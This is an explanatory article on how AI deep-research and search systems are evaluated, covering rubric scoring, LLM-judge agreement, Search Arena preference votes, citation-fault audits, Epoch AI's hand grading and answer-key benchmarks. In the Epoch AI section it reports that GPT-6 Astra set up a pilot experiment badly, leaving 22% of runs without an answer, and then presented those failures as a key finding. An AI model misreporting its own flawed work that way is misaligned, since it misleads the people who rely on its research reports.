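The reviewer belonged to the project team, which includes employees of Meituan, the company that makes LongCat, one of the systems. LongCat scored 68.8 out of 100 in the set of reports that the reviewer's pairs came from, but 82.6 in the main ranking, where it came second, half a point behind ChatGPT. The six other systems in both sets scored slightly lower in the main ranking. LongCat's score for meeting the task requirements was also higher there. That score doesn't depend on the systems it is compared with, so the main ranking must use different LongCat reports, which the human check doesn't cover.

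### A checklist worked through to a score

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write down what a good answer should contain before any system was scored. The benchmark has 101 questions and 2,593 checklist items, and took more than 2,800 hours to make, or about 28 hours per question. One person drafted the question and its items, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning that they had a strong scientific or technical background and were good at designing tasks. They worked only on areas they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject.

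Each item has a weight from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults. An LLM judge decides whether a report satisfies each item fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is the sum of weight × verdict, divided by the sum of the positive weights. One of the questions asks whether social media has done society more good or harm. The researchers illustrate the scoring with three of its items:

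| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers at least five areas of society | +5 | Satisfied | +5 |
| Mentions a policy or regulatory response | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Makes blanket claims, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 | Partially satisfied | −2 |

If these were the only items, the score would be (5 + 0 − 2) / (5 + 3) = 37.5%. A real checklist has about 26 items, so each one usually affects the score much less.

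The researchers also tried a version with only two verdicts, in which "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied". The fault in the third row then no longer lowers the score, which rises to 5/8 = 62.5%. In this version, partial merits earn no credit and partial faults carry no penalty.

The weights, which reflect somebody's opinion of what is important, matter just as much. In the researchers' illustration of the drafting process, rough early versions of these three items have weights of +1, +3 and −5. With those weights, the same verdicts on the same answer would give (1 + 0 − 2.5) / 4 = −37.5%.

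When Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial systems in 2025, Google's Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Almost half of the failures in a typical task were on implicit items, which cover what a well-informed reader would expect without asking. Many of these items test breadth, for example by requiring an answer to mention a treatment's side effects when the user asked only how it works.

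Newer systems meet such requirements much more often. Wu and colleagues adapted many of their criteria from *ResearchRubrics* and a similar benchmark, and three systems scored above 90 out of 100 for meeting task requirements. The scoring scales differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but simple requirement checks may soon stop distinguishing between the best systems.

Longer reports tended to score higher, but the correlation between length and score was fairly weak, at 0.20 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's systems. As with OpenScholar's long answers, it isn't clear how much of this comes from covering more and how much from length itself.

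### Who writes the items

Twenty-six specialists, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, drafted the checklists in *DRACO* (2026) with help from a language model. The checklists cover 100 questions and average 39.3 items each, of which about 20 concern factual accuracy, 9 breadth and depth, 6 presentation and 5 citations.

Perplexity made the benchmark, and its own system came first with 70.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search scored 59.8%, Google's Deep Research 59.0% and the better of two OpenAI systems 52.1%.

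Perplexity made the test harder for its own system by taking the questions from requests where users had seemed unhappy with its answers. Experts also had to revise any task where the system scored above 90% on the draft checklist, which happened with about 45% of tasks. Other choices may have helped the system. The researchers rewrote the questions with more context and a clearer scope, because requests like that tended to succeed on Perplexity. They also compared a Perplexity system running on a 2026 model with OpenAI models from June 2025. The lead may be real, but a benchmark from an outside group would be better evidence.

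*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the same 101 items to all 50 of its tasks. A panel of experts derived the items from 80 existing standards for writing and assessing reports. Using the same items for every task makes it easier to tell whether a system is generally weak at, for instance, logical structure. But the items may fail to separate two good reports, as Lv and colleagues found with general criteria.

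To reduce this risk, an expert in each field lists specific points that an adequate report on the task should contain, and the LLM judge reads this list alongside the 101 items. The list might be especially useful on specialised questions, since Ai2's LLM judge matched near experts more closely than it matched deep experts.

### What the items leave out

A checklist has advantages over a preference. Researchers can apply it to new systems, developers can see which items a report failed, and two people who give different scores can find the item they disagree on.

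However, an answer scored with a checklist gets no credit for a merit that nobody listed. One of Wu and colleagues' two reports on Japan's elderly consumers included a test of how much its estimates depended on their assumptions. That test would add nothing to the score if the checklist only required an estimate of market size.

Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect such differences. They made three new versions of each of 40 reports, one better, one worse and one equally good, and people confirmed the direction of each change. The changes mostly affected the analysis, the wording of claims and the presentation, and left the facts and topics alone. Their usual method, which compares reports with each other on many of the criteria, detected 32 of the 40 improvements. When they rewrote the comparative criteria so that the judge scored each report by itself, it detected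 only 6.

The difference was smaller for the worse versions, with 19 recognised against 14. The researchers used these same reports to choose how large a score change had to be to count, so both methods might do less well on new reports. But the gap on improvements is large. A report can become more useful without meeting any additional requirement, and comparing two reports side by side makes this easier to see.

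A checklist can also fail to penalise a false statement that nobody anticipated. In *DRACO*, nearly all the factual items reward a report for stating an expected fact correctly, and on average only 0.4 items per question penalise a factual error. A report could include every expected fact, add several false claims about other matters and still get full marks for factual accuracy, so the score is closer to a measure of coverage.

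Han and colleagues address part of this problem by extracting claims from the whole report and checking them against the sources it cites. If a claim has no citation of its own, the system looks for one in earlier sentences that the claim depends on. This can reveal unsupported statements that no checklist covers, but it can't show that a cited source is right.

### Whether people and LLM judges agree on single items

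Someone still has to judge whether a report satisfies each item on a checklist. Nine experts did this for the 303 reports in Sharma and colleagues' study, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of three LLM judges. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit makes the verdicts more ambiguous. Part of the drop in macro-F1 comes from having a third verdict, since guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts but 0.33 with three. Even with two verdicts, they report that the best agreement between people was 12–17 points higher than the LLM judges'. The rate of mismatches was somewhat higher for items on references and on how well a report combined its sources.

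The wording of an item strongly affects agreement. Adding a few examples in brackets raised agreement by 1 to 3 points when there were two possible verdicts. But when the researchers had a language model add more detail to the items, agreement fell by about 20 points, to little better than guessing. They suspect that the added detail changed the items' meaning and emphasis. An item that requires "a policy response" is easy to satisfy, but a judge may reject the same answer if the item also describes several laws at length.

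People may find it easier to agree on what belongs in a checklist. Three reviewers decided whether to keep, revise or remove each of Wu and colleagues' draft criteria, and they were unanimous on 93% of them. But the reviewers worked on the same project, and if they kept nearly every criterion, much of this agreement could be due to chance.

A judge that is consistently strict or lenient shifts the whole score. Perplexity's score on *DRACO* was 70.5% when Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the reports, 75.5% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 50.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The ±0.3-point margin published with the 70.5% figure covers only variation between repeated gradings by the same judge.

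All three judges put Perplexity first, but Gemini ranked OpenAI's better system above Claude Opus 4.5, and the other two judges ranked it below. Claude Sonnet's score for Claude Opus 4.6 was 10 points higher than Gemini's, but its score for Google's Deep Research was only 2 points higher. Judges may favour models from their own company, or they may interpret the checklist items differently. In either case, a checklist score is comparable only with other scores from the same judge, and a score of 70% doesn't mean that experts would find 70% of what they wanted in the report.

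## Where human preference and scored tests disagree

Human preferences often conflict with measurements that don't depend on anyone's preference, such as scores on questions with known answers or counts of unsupported statements. In spring 2025, visitors to a public website preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in two-thirds of its comparisons and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in fewer than a third. Both models could search the web, but GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher on a test of short factual questions.

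### Search Arena: votes from the people who asked

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected human preference votes over seven weeks. Anyone could type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and choose one, call a tie or reject both. The published data contain 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. That is roughly one vote per user, so a few people's taste is less likely to dominate than in a small panel.

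The researchers hid the models' names and randomised which answer appeared on the left. They showed some answers in each company's own citation format and others in a common one. The format made no significant difference to the votes or the rankings.

The users who voted had written the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard to notice mistakes. Three annotators, whom the researchers call experts without naming their fields, judged 100 of the comparisons again. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.36.

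To find out which features of an answer went with votes, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every system a strength, s, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They then added the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, multiplied by a coefficient β. If β for length is positive, the longer answer tends to win when the systems are otherwise equal. The last column of the table shows each coefficient as the chance of winning with a one-unit advantage. A unit is one step on the researchers' normalised scale, not one word or one citation.

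| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations correlated with votes for an answer almost as strongly as supporting citations did. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. These results come from about 800 conversations, for which a language model compared each claim with the page it cited. The irrelevant citations included pages on related topics and claims that went slightly beyond their source, so a voter who only glanced at the link might not have noticed a problem.

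The researchers stress that these are correlations. Longer answers usually make more claims and have more citations of every kind, and the researchers don't report controlling for length when they compared supporting and irrelevant citations. Voters may have preferred answers that covered more, and the irrelevant citations may have come with the extra text. Even so, any dislike of irrelevant citations was too weak to outweigh whatever attracted voters to those answers.

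An earlier audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), had people rate how useful the answers of four search engines seemed and check whether the citations supported the text. Engines whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect that some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which makes citations accurate but may make answers less helpful. If the finding depends on the averages of only four engines, it is weak evidence, because a perfectly reversed order would occur by chance one time in 24.

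Some of the Search Arena findings probably hold for experts too, since the experts in Xu and colleagues' study also tended to choose the longer answer. The finding about irrelevant citations is less certain to hold. OpenScholar's raters often accepted answers with invented references, but they had only about five minutes per comparison. Most of the experts in the Ai2 study, who spent much longer and checked some claims, preferred reports with better citations. Researchers could test this by giving experts identical texts, half with supporting links and half with irrelevant ones.

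Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse in the public votes (β = −0.071), but this may depend on what people were asking. When the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. An expert's question about, say, an established theory would not necessarily have either problem.

### Counting faults instead of votes

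*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) counts faults in answers instead of measuring preferences. The audit follows a 2024 study of AI answer engines and covers ordinary AI search and deep research systems. It splits each answer into statements, scores how confident the answer sounds, and builds two grids of statements against sources, one showing which sources the answer cites for each statement and the other showing which sources support it.

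Here are the two grids combined for an invented answer with four statements and three sources:

| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Cited, supports | – | – |
| Statement 2 | – | Cited, doesn't support | Supports, not cited |
| Statement 3 | – | – | – |
| Statement 4 | Cited, supports | – | Supports, not cited |

Two of the three citations (67%) are accurate. The sources could support the statements in four places, and the answer cites two of them, so it is 50% thorough. No listed source supports statement 3. Statement 2 is supported, but the answer cites the wrong page, so a reader who follows the link won't find that support, even though the claim may well be true.

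Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems that Venkit and colleagues tested, and many statements were not supported by the answer's own sources. On debate questions, the systems often gave one-sided answers in a confident tone. Deep research modes were less overconfident, and some cited sources very thoroughly, but they remained highly one-sided. *Cited but Not Verified* reports a similar range for citation support in newer models tested in 2026, so the problem has persisted since 2025.

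Search Arena voters seem to like answers with many citations, but between a fifth and three-fifths of a system's citations may not support the text. Training a model on these votes could therefore increase the number of citations without improving how well they support the text.

Fault counts depend on someone's judgement of what a fault is. Giving only one side is a fault in an answer about whether a city should ban cars, but not in one about whether air below freezing contains heat. A measure of balance could therefore reward a system for presenting a settled question as open, as NotebookLM did in one answer about superconductors. Fault counts also give little credit for merit, so a one-sentence answer could get perfect citation scores.

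### Epoch AI: a tie on benchmarks and a gap in hand grading

The research group Epoch AI found a more recent conflict when it tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In the hand grading, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the two models roughly tie on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record at the time.

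*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains what such percentages mean in its summary of an earlier round, from October. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect of an employee, and the score is the share of these items that the model's work meets. At 100%, Epoch would be content to automate the task. A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

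In October, the six models made one attempt at each of 11 tasks in five areas, without human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models had about as much context as a new employee would get. Only some of the tasks, such as short research reports, resemble writing an open-ended search answer, while others involved designing graphics or building interactive data tools.

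The previous versions of the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. If the two rounds used comparable tasks, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points between October and November, while OpenAI's didn't improve.

Graders can notice mistakes that a test of final answers can miss. For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The data were real, but a competent researcher would have recognised the flaw in the set-up and started again.

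Hong and colleagues say that the models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. Most benchmarks test clearly defined work because it is easier to grade, which could explain why two models tie on the index but not in the hand grading. The index can also hide differences between benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier pair overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Small differences in the overall score mean little, since Epoch's October newsletter gives GPT-6 Astra 169 instead of 166.

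The 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would run from −3 to 37, so the models could be equally good at such work.

Hong and colleagues' October summary doesn't identify the graders or mention hiding the models' names from them. If the graders knew which model they were grading, their expectations may have influenced how they graded borderline items.

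Another test of realistic work puts the models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. Both results could be right, since Epoch's research and graphics are a small and unusual sample of office work. But for the same reason, the 17-point gap isn't a reliable general measure of how useful the two models are.

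### The case for an answer key

Disputes about graders largely disappear when a question has one correct answer. The best-known web search test of this kind is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that it has 1,266 questions, which people wrote to be hard to solve but easy to mark. The question writers checked that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them. An invented question in this style, which could take hours to answer but seconds to mark, might ask for the engineer who installed a heat pump in a town hall, later moved to a firm that went bankrupt, and wrote a book about canals.

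In scored tests, a language model usually does the marking, but it only has to decide whether two short answers match. Anyone can repeat the test, and a developer can compare successive versions of a system without rehiring the same experts. The result doesn't depend on the answer's length or number of links.

Running the systems is expensive, however, because each question requires many searches, so several research teams have used only part of the test. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 120 questions, half for development and half for validation, and *AgentFugue* (2026) uses a random sample of 200. At a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 60 questions, 7 with 200 and 3 with all 1,266.

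A test can also be too hard or too easy to rank systems. Miroyan and colleagues ran ten of the models from Search Arena on 500 BrowseComp questions, and they got almost none right. Those models are now old, and their scores say nothing about current systems. Even at the time, the results couldn't show which of them was best. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was too easy for the same models:

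| Model, with search | Search Arena win rate | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro, extended search | 63.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3% | 91.2% |

All ten models scored between 89% and 94%, with margins of error of about 2.5 points, so the test can't show that GPT-4o mini was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also can't show that voters ignored accuracy, because the models hardly differed in accuracy on easy factual questions.

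Newer tests are designed to cover more of what a search system does. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes BrowseComp-Plus, which separates a system's reasoning from its ability to find pages, so a low score can help a developer see which part needs work. WideSearch requires many facts at once, such as the same details about every item in a long list, and *AgentFugue* describes it as rewarding coverage more than depth. It comes closest of these tests to measuring breadth, though only for subjects where everyone can agree on what belongs in the list.

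### The case against an answer key

A system can get full marks on BrowseComp by replying with a name, without deciding which facts a reader needs, explaining how they fit together or weighing conflicting evidence. Somebody choosing between a gas boiler and a heat pump needs an answer that does all three, and a model that excels at finding obscure names may still put the running costs after ten paragraphs on refrigerants. MindSearch's closed-answer scores had the same limitation.

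Only 19.3% of the questions in Search Arena were factual lookups. Most of the others asked for an analysis, a recommendation, instructions or something else with no single correct answer. BrowseComp questions were longer than those in Search Arena, averaging 103 words against 57, and read more like puzzles than ordinary search queries.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares relying on benchmarks to looking for a lost object under a streetlight because it is easy to see there, even though the object may be elsewhere. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train their models for a particular benchmark. Scores can then rise faster than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

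Closed-answer tests are still relevant to long answers. A system can't report a hard fact it can't find, so a very low score suggests problems with breadth and factuality. A high score is less informative because a good report takes more than finding facts.

### How to interpret a disagreement

Raters can prefer the less accurate of two systems even when they notice every error, so a disagreement between preferences and test scores doesn't have to mean that the raters were fooled or the test was pointless. Suppose system A answers 90% of questions correctly and system B 80%, their errors are independent, and raters always notice errors and prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Only A is right on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of questions, and only B is right on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. On the other 74%, both are right or both are wrong, so raters have to choose on other grounds. If they choose B on 60% of those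 because it explains things better, B wins 8 + 44 = 52% of all comparisons.

There are several other possible explanations, and researchers can test for each:

| Possible explanation | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate intervals for both results, and add questions or tasks |
| The test is too easy or too hard | See whether the systems' scores differ by more than the margin of error |
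| The questions differ | Count only the votes on questions like those in the test |
| The systems ran differently | Repeat both evaluations with the same version, tools and time limit |
| Raters reward appearance | Change only the length or the citations, and collect new votes |
| Raters miss errors | Have them compare long answers to questions with a known answer |
| The test ignores a real merit | Ask raters for reasons, and have others check for that merit |

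Search Arena had users compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in a general chat setting, with the citations hidden. Of 544 votes, 143 favored the version with search, 156 favored the version without it, and 245 were ties. Yet search greatly improved Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA. On factual questions alone, voters did prefer the version with search (p = 0.012). The votes and test scores seemed to conflict largely because searching made little difference for many of the chat questions.

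It is hard to tell whether raters reward appearance. When Miroyan and colleagues recalculated the models' strengths to account for length, number of citations and type of source, the gaps between the models shrank. This would happen if voters cared about superficial features, but also if better models wrote longer answers because they had more to say. In the second case, the adjustment would remove some of their real advantage. The researchers acknowledge that the number of citations may be related to coverage and factuality.

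The most direct test of raters' factual judgement would combine human preference with scored tests. Researchers could ask two systems to explain their answers to questions with a known answer, and keep the pairs in which exactly one system was right. Raters would then compare the explanations without seeing the known answer. If they chose the correct one 90% of the time, their votes would be a good guide to accuracy on that kind of question, but at 55%, even a large majority for one system would be weak evidence that it was right.

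Epoch could most easily check its result by having new graders score the same work without knowing which model produced it. If the 17-point gap vanished, the original graders' expectations or habits would be the likely cause. If it remained, Epoch could compare the gap on well-defined tasks with the gap on open-ended ones. A gap only on the open-ended tasks would suggest that Fable 5.2 has better judgement, which the index doesn't measure well. A similar gap on coding and data analysis would be more puzzling, because benchmarks are supposed to measure those abilities.
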